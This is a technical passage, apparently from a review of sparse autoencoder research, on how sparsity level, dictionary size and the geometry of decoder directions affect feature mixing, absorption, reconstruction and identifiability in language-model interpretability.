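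Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but less of it. At L0 = 18 many latents were still correct, whereas at L0 = 5 all of them were affected. The damage from a low L0 can also last. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at L0 = 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE found the correct features. When they started at L0 = 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data and ending at the same L0, can therefore learn different dictionaries.

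### How mixing lowers the error

Suppose A and B are perpendicular features of strength 1, and an SAE can use only one latent per activation. A is present alone 40% of the time, both are present 40% of the time, and neither is present the remaining 20%. A latent that points along A reconstructs A perfectly but misses B when both are present, which gives an error of 1 in those cases and 0.4 on average. If the latent instead points along 0.6A + 0.4B, the error rises to 0.31 when A is alone but falls to 0.08 when both are present, and the average drops to 0.15.

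Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this example to prove that the correct dictionary does not minimise the error when L0 is too low. A second theorem extends the result to any number of perpendicular features. If some activations contain more features than the SAE has active latents, a small tilt away from the correct dictionary lowers the error. Training will therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

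They saw this in a smaller model with five features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. They started an SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with L0 = 1.8. The latents for the four features each picked up some of the fifth feature, but none of one another. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount of the fifth feature. With L0 below 1.7, the latents were so distorted that the researchers could no longer analyse them systematically.

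When the features were uncorrelated, there was no mixing. This doesn't quite fit the second theorem, which predicts positive mixing for any two features that are sometimes present together, even if they are negatively correlated. This is probably because the SAE in the theorem has no fixed offsets. A trained SAE can use its decoder offset to supply the average amount of a feature it leaves out. Tilting a latent towards that feature then helps only if the feature is more common than usual when the latent is active, and tilting it away helps if the feature is less common.

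An experiment by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) in *Feature Hedging* supports this explanation. They trained an SAE with one latent on data containing two independent features, the second of which was present 20% of the time. The latent matched the first feature exactly, and the decoder offset contained the second feature at strength 0.2.

That paper introduced the term feature hedging for the mixing that occurs when an SAE has too few latents for the features. In one test with two features and a single latent, the second feature appeared only when the first was present, in 20% of those cases. The latent's encoder and decoder directions both contained the second feature at about a quarter of the first one's weight. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the mixing didn't make the latent active any more often. A stronger penalty did help when the features were only weakly correlated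 and the second could also appear alone, since the mixed latent then activated in more cases and incurred a larger penalty.

### Signs of mixing in language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so evidence that latents mix them has to be indirect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, averaged over all pairs. If two latents for perpendicular features each pick up the same third feature with weight 0.3, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. In the 50-feature model, the average similarity was lowest at the correct L0.

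They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. In both models, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. They also used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a known concept from the values of a few latents. Performance on a benchmark of over 100 such tasks peaked at around the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

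*Feature Hedging* tests for mixing by changing the size of the dictionary. If an SAE had mixed a missing feature into its existing latents, adding a latent for that feature should remove it from the others. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training both the original and the enlarged versions on the same text. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the remaining movement was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted even at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

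In one case, a single added latent came to respond to CSS files in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link such files. Adding a latent can therefore change the directions of the old ones, so the latents of a smaller SAE are not simply a subset of those in a larger one.

Very low L0 increased this effect in BatchTopK SAEs too, but much less than a small dictionary did. This is weaker evidence against low L0 than the probing results are, although the test was designed to detect missing latents and may not capture all the mixing that low L0 causes.

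### Feature absorption

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still represent the features misleadingly. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed this by training an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The first feature was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered them all. The researchers then made the second feature appear only with the first, just as the word "short" always starts with S. The first latent no longer activated when the second feature was present, and the second latent output the sum of both features, which is called feature absorption.

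To see why this happens, let f₁ be the general feature and f₂ the specific one, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The latents are:

- Latent 1 detects f₁ − δf₂ and writes f₁.
- Latent 2 detects f₂ and writes f₂ + δf₁.

When only f₁ is present, latent 1 has the value 1 and latent 2 is silent. When both are present, latent 1 has the value 1 − δ and latent 2 has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

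(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂.

The reconstruction is correct for every δ, but the sum of the latent values is 2 − δ, so it falls from 2 to 1 as absorption increases. In the toy model, f₁ is present alone 20% of the time and both features are present 5% of the time, so the average sum falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The reconstruction error doesn't change, and the sparsity penalty favours full absorption. This calculation lets latent 2's decoder direction grow longer. If we keep its length at 1, as most SAEs do, the sum for an activation with both features still falls, from 2 to about 1.41.

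TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in them too, probably because representing two features with one latent frees another latent to reduce the error elsewhere. In the earlier example, B never appeared without A. An SAE with one latent along A and another along A + B would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, which is full absorption. Reconstruction error alone can therefore favour absorption when L0 is too low.

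A real example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. One latent is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A latent specific to the word "short" is active instead. Its decoder direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's is, but its activation on this token is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting the "short" latent to zero strongly impaired the model's ability to name the word's first letter. This effect disappeared when the "starts with S" component was removed from the latent first.

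They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it at lower L0 and in larger dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place. In the toy model, weaker absorption also occurred when the specific feature appeared with the general one only 95% of the time.

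Changing the size of the dictionary can't solve both problems, since hedging gets worse in smaller dictionaries and absorption gets worse in larger ones. Matryoshka SAEs try to reduce absorption by training nested parts of the dictionary, from small to large, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself. But the small inner parts then suffer from hedging. *Feature Hedging* reduced the weight of the inner parts in the loss, multiplying it by about 0.75 for each step inwards. This improved results on several tests compared with both equal weights and an ordinary SAE. (Other researchers have tried penalties on overlapping decoder directions.)

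### Does a language model have a true L0?

The correct L0 depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the data. In the toy model, the SAE has one latent for each feature, and the correct L0 is the average number of features present. A language model probably has more features than any SAE trained on it has latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a similar case by giving an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features. The best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number present among the 25 most common features, and even at that L0 some mixing remained.

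A single average L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others. In Gemma 2 2B, an L0 of 750 appeared to reduce mixing in some latents and increase it in others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK SAEs in this range. The overlap measure can't identify an exact L0, because for one Gemma layer it barely changed over a wide range of values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

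Other tests have given different answers. *A is for Absorption* found that the latents for first letters were most accurate with L0 between 25 and 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B, and between 50 and 100 in the second half. The best value varied from letter to letter, and the paper warns against inferring an optimal L0 from these results. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise between their tests, but two of those tests favour values above 400. These results are good evidence that L0 affects which features an SAE finds, but not that a language model has one correct L0.

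### How accuracy relates to other tests

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. They call the sparsity-fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. At L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs preserved the model's predictions best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing (which uses a different sparsity penalty) and ReLU SAEs.

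Matryoshka SAEs came fifth in this ranking but first on five of the other measures, mostly at L0 between 40 and 200. Two of these were absorption and sparse probing. The other three test whether an SAE separates concepts:

- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier that should detect, say, a person's profession, but has also learned to rely on gender. Researchers set a few gender-related latents to zero and check whether the classifier improves.
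- **Targeted probe perturbation** sets the latents for one class to zero and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.
- **RAVEL** changes one attribute of a thing and checks that the others stay the same. For example, the model should come to place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

The rankings also differ elsewhere. Gated SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than P-annealing SAEs but had more absorption. ReLU SAEs also did worse than all other designs on absorption and the three separation tests, so low accuracy and poor features sometimes go together. But large ReLU SAEs with L0 above 200 had the best scores on probing with a single latent.

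The tests also respond differently to dictionary size and L0:

| Test | Effect of a larger dictionary | L0 that does best |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | Better | High |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Low |
| Avoiding absorption | Worse for nearly all designs | High |
| Removing spurious correlations | Worse for most designs, better for Matryoshka | Moderate |
| Sparse probing | Little difference | Moderate |

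Some of these tests have weaknesses. The tests for absorption, sparse probing and the separation of concepts need labelled examples, so they cover only a small part of what a language model represents. Probing scores fell in a narrow range, so they barely distinguish the designs. Matryoshka SAEs had a clear advantage at removing spurious correlations in Gemma 2 2B but none in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect this is because the smaller model represents the tested concepts less well.

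Their use of "necessary" to describe the curve also needs qualification. In the 50-feature toy model, the correct dictionary did worse on the curve than a badly mixed one whenever L0 was too low. A poor score at low L0 is therefore not enough to reject an SAE, but a poor score at every L0 is much stronger evidence against it.

### Preserving what a linear readout can recover

A different response is to change what counts as error, since squared error gives little weight to low-variance directions that may matter to a researcher. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trains SAEs to preserve what a linear readout can recover from the activations. A linear readout is a weighted sum of an activation's entries that predicts some quantity, such as whether a text is positive or negative. ("Decoder" in the title refers to these readouts, not to the SAE's own decoder.)

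Let X be a table of n activations, one per row, and let X̂ be their reconstructions. The method uses ridge regression, which finds the best readout while penalising large weights. For any list y of n target values, the readout's predictions are K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nρI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and ρ sets the strength of the penalty on the weights. A second readout, fitted to the reconstructions, gives the predictions K_X̂ y. The distortion measures how much the two sets of predictions differ, averaged over random targets:

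distortion = ‖K_X − K_X̂‖² / ‖K_X‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The training loss adds a small multiple of an estimate of this distortion to the usual squared error. The squared error is still necessary because the distortion is also zero when the reconstruction is a rotated copy of the activations, which the model's later layers could not use.

In the earlier example with the activations (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), an SAE that loses the second entry has an unexplained variance of only 10%, but its distortion is 24% when nρ = 2. In general, losing a direction with a total squared size of s·nρ raises the squared error by an amount proportional to s, but raises the numerator of the distortion by only (s/(s + 1))². Going from s = 1 to s = 100 therefore makes the increase in squared error 100 times as large, but the increase in the distortion's numerator only about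 four times as large.

Deshpande tested the method on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and a target of 32 active. He trained three pairs of SAEs on 100 million tokens each. Both SAEs in a pair started from the same values and saw the same text in the same order, but only one used the new loss. The SAEs trained with the new loss had 10.6 to 11.4% less distortion than their counterparts, with slightly lower squared error and slightly fewer active latents. With the new loss, 67 to 69% of the random targets tested were clearly easier to recover and 9 to 10% were clearly harder. Weighting the distortion more heavily reduced it by about 24% but raised the squared error by about 7%.

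The new SAEs did not do better on every test. On ordinary text, they kept GPT-2's predictions slightly closer to its original predictions than the ordinary SAEs did. But on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary SAEs. In a separate pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes that used only five latents did slightly worse with the new loss. This evidence is limited to one layer of a small model and, for the probing test, a single pair of SAEs.

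It does show that two SAEs with almost the same error and L0 can preserve different information. But the method can't detect absorption, because the distortion depends only on the reconstructions. In the two-latent example above, the SAEs with and without absorption give identical reconstructions, so their distortion and squared error are the same.

### How to judge a geometric constraint

A constraint on the geometry of an SAE could improve reconstruction without improving the features, or the reverse, so researchers need to measure the two separately. The results above suggest five comparisons with an SAE trained without the constraint:

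- **Accuracy at equal L0 and dictionary size**, for several values of L0, from about 20 to at least 200. If a constraint raises the error only at low L0, it may be preventing mixing.
- **Recovery of known features** in artificial data, including correlated features and features that appear only together with a more general one.
- **Absorption, sparse probing and separation of concepts** in a real language model, also at equal L0 and dictionary size, because both affect the scores.
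- **The language model's performance on specific tasks** when it runs on the reconstructions, as well as its average loss on ordinary text.
- **Repeated training runs**, with the same starting values and data for both SAEs in each pair.

Lower overlap between decoder directions should not count as a success if the constraint penalises that overlap directly. In *Sparse but Wrong*, low overlap was a useful sign of correct features partly because the training loss did not reward it.

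## How does the angle between decoder directions affect reconstruction?

Overlap between decoder directions can raise or lower an SAE's reconstruction error. It increases encoder error by making the encoder's estimates of latent activations less accurate. But when the SAE may use only a few latents, overlap can reduce truncation error, because an active latent can supply part of what a missing one would have added. Which effect is larger depends on which latents are active together, and most pairs in a large dictionary are rarely active at the same time.

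### Two overlapping directions

Take two decoder directions d₁ and d₂, each of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.3. Let the activation be x = d₁ + d₂, so both features have the value 1. The squared length of x is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6.

The simplest encoder is tied, meaning that each latent detects the same direction that it writes, with unit length and no offset. Its reading for latent 1 is

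d₁ · x = 1 + 0.3 = 1.3,

and the reading for latent 2 is the same. The extra 0.3 is cross-talk, the part of a latent's reading that comes from other features. The reconstruction is 1.3x, so the error is 0.3x, or 9% of the squared length. The code (1, 1) would have rebuilt x exactly, so all of this is encoder error.

If the SAE may use only one latent, the best value for latent 1 is again 1.3, which captures 1.3² = 1.69 of the 2.6 and leaves 35% unexplained. With perpendicular directions, one latent would leave 50% unexplained. Overlap helps because latent 1 also captures the part of d₂ that lies along d₁.

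For a general cosine c, the tied encoder leaves a share c² of the squared length when both latents are active, and the best single latent leaves (1 − c)/2:

| Cosine | Both latents, tied encoder | Best single latent |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 9% | 65% |
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 20% |

The sign of the cosine does not affect the encoder error, but it does affect truncation error, which here falls with positive overlap and rises with negative overlap. Even positive overlap does not reduce truncation error when d₁ occurs alone. In that case, the tied encoder gives latent 1 an activation of 1 and latent 2 a false activation of 0.3, which adds 9% error unless a threshold sets the false activation to zero.

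### Mutual coherence and the recovery guarantee

With thousands of overlapping directions, one activation might have several equally sparse codes, and even a unique code might be hard to find. Classical sparse coding theory deals with both problems through the mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions:

μ = max |dᵢ · dⱼ|, over all i ≠ j.

If an activation has an exact code with k active latents, and

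k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then no other code is as sparse, and standard algorithms find it. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, proved this for two of them. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one latent at a time and refits all the values after each addition. Basis pursuit looks for the exact code with the smallest L1 sum.

The uniqueness part follows by contradiction. If two different codes with at most k active latents gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. Let c be the largest weight in this combination by magnitude. The other directions must cancel the one weighted by c, and each contributes at most μ|c| along it, so there must be at least 1/μ of them. Cancellation therefore needs 2k ≥ 1 + 1/μ, which the condition rules out. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*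 (Donoho and Elad, 2003) introduced the name "spark" for the smallest number of directions that can cancel in this way. Every code with at most k active latents is unique exactly when k is less than half the spark.

Matching pursuit also selects a correct latent under the same condition, k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. If c is now the value with the largest magnitude in the true code, the reading for its latent is at least |c|(1 − (k − 1)μ), because the other k − 1 latents can each reduce it by at most μ|c|. A latent outside the code has a reading of at most kμ|c|, which is smaller when the condition holds. The same argument applies at each later step.

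*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) discusses this theory in connection with SAEs and gives the looser condition μ(k − 1) < 1. That condition rules out cancellation among k directions, but uniqueness requires ruling it out among 2k directions.

### The Welch bound

When directions outnumber dimensions, μ cannot be zero. For m directions in n dimensions, the Welch bound is

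μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

The lower bound on the largest squared cosine between decoder directions follows from the m × m matrix of dot products, DᵀD. Its diagonal entries are all 1 and its rank is at most n, so its squared entries sum to at least m²/n. Subtracting m for the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries, m(m − 1), gives an average squared cosine of at least (m − n)/(n(m − 1)). The largest squared cosine is at least as large as this average.

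Gemma 2 2B has activations with 2,304 entries. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, the bound is

μ ≥ √(14,080 / (2,304 × 16,383)) ≈ 0.019.

The guarantee then covers at most 26 active latents (k < 26.4). Reaching this limit requires every pair of decoder directions to have the same absolute cosine. The coherence of random directions shrinks roughly as √(log m / n), according to *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization* (2008). At this size it is about 0.1, which lowers the limit to four or five latents. Dense latents in a trained SAE often come in nearly opposite pairs, so its coherence may be close to 1, in which case the guarantee covers only one active latent.

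A one-pass encoder needs a stricter condition than matching pursuit because it has to choose all k latents at once. The reading of the weakest true latent must exceed every false reading. By the same reasoning as before, this is certain only if k < (1 + r/μ)/2, where r is the ratio of the smallest value in the code to the largest. With μ = 0.0193 and r = 0.1, the limit on k is 3, compared with 26 for matching pursuit. Even when the encoder picks the right latents, their values still contain cross-talk.

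Real activations also do not have exact sparse codes. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, showed that recovery can remain stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. But guarantees for inexact codes can be weak. Another of Tropp's theorems covers matching pursuit when kμ is at most 1/3, which here means k = 17. It limits the length of the error to √(1 + 6k) times the smallest possible, or about 10 times, so the squared error can be about 100 times the smallest possible. If the best code left 1% of the squared length unexplained, the theorem would allow an error as large as the activation itself.

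### Worst cases and typical cases

These limits are low because the guarantee must hold for every set of k latents, including sets whose overlaps all add up. Suppose 80 latents are active with the value 1, and every pair has an absolute cosine of 0.0193. If all the cosines are positive, a tied encoder outputs 1 + 79 × 0.0193 ≈ 2.5 for each latent. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical cross-talk is then about √79 × 0.0193 ≈ 0.17, and the squared encoder error is only about 3% of the squared length.

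Tropp calls coherence a "blunt instrument", since it depends only on the most similar pair. He proposes the cumulative coherence μ₁(k), which is the largest total overlap between one direction and k others. The guarantee then holds whenever μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1. In one of his examples, the directions form a sequence in which neighbours have cosine β, directions two apart have β², and so on. With β = 0.2, the ordinary guarantee covers two active latents. But the total overlap with any one direction stays below 2β/(1 − β) = 0.5, so the refined guarantee covers any number. (This dictionary has no more directions than dimensions, so an SAE could not match it.)

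Even the best coherence guarantee grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions, a limit that *Probabilistic Recovery Guarantees for Sparsely Corrupted Signals* (2012) calls the "square-root bottleneck". Mathematicians have got past it by asking what happens for most codes instead of all of them. *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries* (2015) describes a later result of Tropp's for k directions chosen at random. With high probability, combinations of the chosen directions nearly keep the length of their codes if two conditions hold:

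- μ is at most on the order of 1/log m.
- The squared spectral norm of D, which is the most that D can stretch the squared length of a code, is at most on the order of m/(k log m).

For an evenly spread dictionary, the squared spectral norm is m/n, so k can be on the order of n/log m, which is about 240 in the Gemma example. This shows that the average case is much less restrictive than the limit of 26, but 240 is not a threshold because the theory leaves out a constant factor.

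The average-case results assume that the active latents are chosen at random. *Where is Randomness Needed to Break the Square-Root Bottleneck?* (2010) showed that if the dictionary contains a large enough group of directions with much lower coherence than the rest, the active latents within that group can be arbitrary. Most earlier results also assumed that every set of k latents is equally likely, but *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) extended them to two kinds of uneven distribution. Features in text occur very unevenly. For example, the feature "starts with S" occurs whenever the word "short" does. Reconstruction for a language model could therefore be worse than these results suggest if its strongly overlapping features tend to occur together.

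### How SAEs absorb cross-talk

An SAE can reduce cross-talk without moving its decoder directions apart. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, analysed how, by substituting the reconstruction plus its error r for the activation in the encoder formula. For every active latent i, this gives

zᵢ = (wᵢ · dᵢ)zᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · dⱼ)zⱼ + bᵢ + wᵢ · r,

where the sum runs over all j ≠ i, wᵢ is the latent's encoder direction and bᵢ is its offset. The sum is the cross-talk, and the other terms can compensate for it.

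They started with a tied encoder with unit-length directions and no offset, and relaxed one restriction at a time. In the example with cosine 0.3 and both features at 1, the options are:

- With all the restrictions in place, only rotation helps. Costa and Tolooshams prove that a small training step on an activation with two active latents reduces their squared cosine. Pairs that are never active together feel no such direct pressure.
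- An offset of −0.3 corrects the reading from 1.3 to 1, but an offset can only cancel the average cross-talk. If the second feature has the value 2, latent 1 still reads 1.3, and if it is absent, latent 1 reads 0.7.
- Multiplying the encoder direction by 1/1.3 ≈ 0.77 (the encoder gain) also gives a reading of 1. But when the first feature occurs alone, the reading drops to 0.77.
- An untied encoder can use the direction (d₁ − 0.3d₂)/0.91, which reads 1 from d₁ and 0 from d₂. The reading is correct for every combination of the two features, and the decoder directions keep their cosine of 0.3.

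The last option works perfectly for one pair but, as in the three-colour example, a single encoder direction cannot suit every set of partners. (Encoders that choose latents one at a time can avoid some cross-talk by picking directions that barely overlap.)

To measure how much overlap matters in practice, Costa and Tolooshams define the effective interference between two latents:

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × P(both active) × E[zᵢzⱼ when both are active].

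Two latents whose decoder directions have cosine 0.9 have an effective interference of 0 if they are never active together. Two latents with cosine 0.3 have an effective interference of 0.003 if they are active together on 1% of tokens, each with the value 1. Positive interference makes the reconstruction longer than it would be if the directions were orthogonal, and negative interference makes it shorter. The sign alone doesn't determine whether accuracy improves, because the error also depends on how well the reconstruction lines up with the activation.

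They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 40. In the restricted SAEs of all four types, the total squared overlap between decoder directions rose during training, while the squared effective interference fell from its peak. Pairs of directions that were often or strongly active together ended up nearly perpendicular or with negative cosines, but other pairs did not. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) likewise found that SAE directions did not become nearly perpendicular without a penalty.

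Adding an offset, a gain or an untied encoder let some frequently active pairs keep positive cosines. The learned offsets and gains were close to the values the theory predicts from the average cross-talk, typically differing by 0.03 to 0.06 for TopK and BatchTopK and by 0.11 to 0.15 for Matryoshka and JumpReLU. With untied encoders, which most SAEs use, the positive and negative interactions had a combined magnitude of 40 to 50% of the reconstruction's squared length. They partly cancelled, leaving a net positive contribution of about 15 to 25%. However, the encoder directions hardly depended on the decoder directions of their frequent partners.

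These results suggest that a penalty on every pair of directions would mostly act on pairs that matter little for reconstruction because their latents are rarely active together. At an L0 of 40 and with 16,384 latents in use, an average pair is active together on about 6 tokens in a million. For pairs that occur together, a penalty could remove positive overlap that an untied encoder already handles. But Costa and Tolooshams did not test whether the remaining overlap lowers reconstruction error, and their theory assumes that the set of active latents stays fixed.

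### When do separate training runs agree?

Overlap also affects whether an SAE is identifiable, meaning that separate training runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Suppose a dictionary contains the perpendicular unit vectors e₁ and e₂, and unit vectors along e₁ + 0.5e₂ and 0.5e₁ + e₂. The activation e₁ + e₂ can be reconstructed exactly with a value of 1 on each of the first two latents, or with a value of about 0.745 on each of the other two. Both codes have zero reconstruction error and an L0 of 2, so neither metric favors one over the other.

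In their account, each set of active latents spans a flat patch, and the SAE approximates the curved surface on which the activations lie with many such patches. They prove that separate runs nearly agree under four conditions:

- The reconstruction error is low on essentially every activation.
- The training data cover the surface densely enough.
- Latents occur in varied combinations and with varied values, so that no two are always active together.
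- The patches are distinct enough that different codes cannot give nearly the same reconstruction.

The last condition is a restricted isometry property, which requires D to nearly preserve the lengths of sparse codes:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

The classical version requires this for every possible set of latents, which is infeasible to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for sets formed by combining the active latents of two codes that occur in the data. They combine the latents of two codes because the difference between the codes can involve all the latents active in either one.

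A simplified case shows why the error has to be low. Suppose two SAEs share a dictionary, and both reconstruct an activation with an error of length e. Their reconstructions are at most 2e apart, so their codes differ by at most 2e/√(1 − δ). If e is 0.01, the codes are nearly identical unless δ is close to 1. In the Pythia-160M experiments described below, the squared error was 0.15 to 0.18 for activations of length 1, so e was about 0.4. The codes could then differ by 0.8 or more, which is nearly the length of the activation. The theory therefore guarantees little at the error levels of real SAEs. After the paper was accepted, its authors checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean and replaced their original assumption about varied values, which was too weak, with a stronger one.

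Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three steps. AbsTopK keeps the k readings with the largest absolute values, so a latent can be negative and the SAE no longer needs pairs of opposite directions. The iSAE adds a penalty on squared cosines among the 2k latents with the largest absolute readings for each activation. The iSAE-ME also replaces the one-pass encoder with a five-step one. They trained all four versions on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents, k = 40 and 512 million tokens:

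| Design | Squared error | Agreement on active latents | Similarity of dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

After the two dictionaries are matched, agreement is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched directions.

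According to the paper's abstract, the method lowers error and improves stability, but no version clearly did both on Pythia-160M. The iSAE was more stable than TopK but less accurate, and most of its extra stability came from allowing negative values. Compared with AbsTopK, adding the geometric penalty barely changed the error and reduced agreement between runs. The iSAE-ME had 11% less error than TopK, but its runs agreed slightly less on which latents were active, although their values were closer. It was more accurate because of its stronger encoder, which is consistent with the earlier evidence on encoder error.

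The penalty did improve the dictionary in one respect. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, agreement on active latents rose from 0.40 with the AbsTopK dictionaries to 0.47 with the iSAE ones. On the vision model DINOv2, the penalty also raised agreement with the ordinary encoder from 0.52 to 0.59, again with almost no change in error.

In further tests on Pythia-160M, the iSAE-ME preserved the model's predictions best but was worst at removing spurious correlations, scoring 0.29 against 0.38 for TopK. The penalty raised AbsTopK's score for removing spurious correlations from 0.33 to 0.35 and its score for targeted probe perturbation from 0.031 to 0.043, but the iSAE did not beat plain TopK on either test.

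The results were much better on artificial data made from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. The iSAE-ME had a squared error of 0.001 and an agreement of 0.997. The Welch bound limits the coherence guarantee to 15 active latents at this size, so recovery succeeded far beyond the worst-case limit. However, every combination of directions was equally likely, and TopK was at a disadvantage because half the true values were negative.

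When the true directions overlapped more, the penalty raised the squared error from 0.303 to 0.319 but improved agreement from 0.39 to 0.50. A geometric constraint can therefore make codes more consistent but reconstruction slightly worse.

### What optimal dictionaries look like

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies which angles between decoder directions are optimal under the standard loss with an L1 penalty, assuming a perfect encoder. For the dictionary to be optimal, the cosines between one latent's decoder direction and those of the other latents must be compatible with how the other latents behave when that latent is inactive.

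With two latents, the condition reduces to a simple range. Let M be the average value of latent 2 over all activations, and suppose it is sometimes zero. While latent 1 is silent, let the smallest and largest values of latent 2 be p and q. Then the cosine between their directions must satisfy

1 − q/M ≤ cos θ ≤ 1 − p/M,

and the same must hold with the latents exchanged. If the two are independent and rarely active, p is 0 and q is much larger than M, so any angle is allowed. If latent 2 averages 1 but never falls below 0.8 while latent 1 is silent, the cosine can be at most 0.2. An optimal dictionary can therefore contain strongly overlapping directions, depending on when their latents are active.

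The condition also explains why hierarchical features are a problem. If latent 1 represents dogs and latent 2 represents labradors, latent 2 is 0 whenever latent 1 is 0. Both p and q are then 0, so the pair can be optimal only if the cosine is 1, which would make the two directions identical. The SAE can avoid this by splitting "dog" into separate breeds, or through feature absorption, in which the dog latent stays inactive for labradors. Increasing the angle between the two directions would not remove the pressure toward splitting or absorption.

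Leaving the labrador direction out of the dictionary does not help either. Dorrell shows that an optimal "dog" latent would then pick up some of the labrador direction, even if the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular. Chanin and colleagues found similar mixing in SAEs with too few latents.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, he found no violations on text like the SAE's training data, but he did find violations when he applied the SAE to French and German Wikipedia, to computer code or to other layers. Satisfying the condition is fairly weak evidence that the SAE is optimal, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and rarely active latents can satisfy it at almost any angle.

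Wider dictionaries tend to have more overlap under this objective. In the example with cosine 0.3, the code (1, 1) has an L1 sum of 2. A new latent pointing along d₁ + d₂ could reconstruct the same activation by itself, with a value of √2.6 ≈ 1.61. This would lower both the L1 penalty and the number of active latents, but the new latent's cosine with each of the original directions would be 0.81. Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, an optimal dictionary can have a separate latent for every direction in which activations lie from the decoder offset.

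High coherence can be optimal even in a small dictionary. Dorrell derives that, when the L1 penalty is small, the best SAE for a quantity that varies along a single line uses one latent if the quantity is active less than half the time, and two latents with opposite decoder directions if it is active more often. These directions have an absolute cosine of 1, the highest possible, but the two latents produce no cross-talk because they are never active together.

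## What happens when concepts are not separable in the way the encoder assumes?

A concept is separable if an SAE's encoder can draw a boundary in activation space between the activations that contain the concept and those that don't. If the concept's activations form a shape that the encoder can't separate from the rest, no single latent can fire on all of them and on nothing else. The SAE may still reconstruct those activations well, using several latents that each respond to other concepts too. The encoder sets the boundary, so the angles between decoder directions do not determine it.

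Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out which boundaries each SAE design can draw. They tested their predictions on artificial clusters, a two-layer language model trained on an artificial grammar, and an image model, but not on a large language model.

### The encoder as a projection

An encoder first computes a list of readings, v = Ex + b, and then turns the readings into a code. Hindupur and colleagues describe the second step as a projection, which picks the point closest to v in a set S of allowed codes:

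z = the point π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

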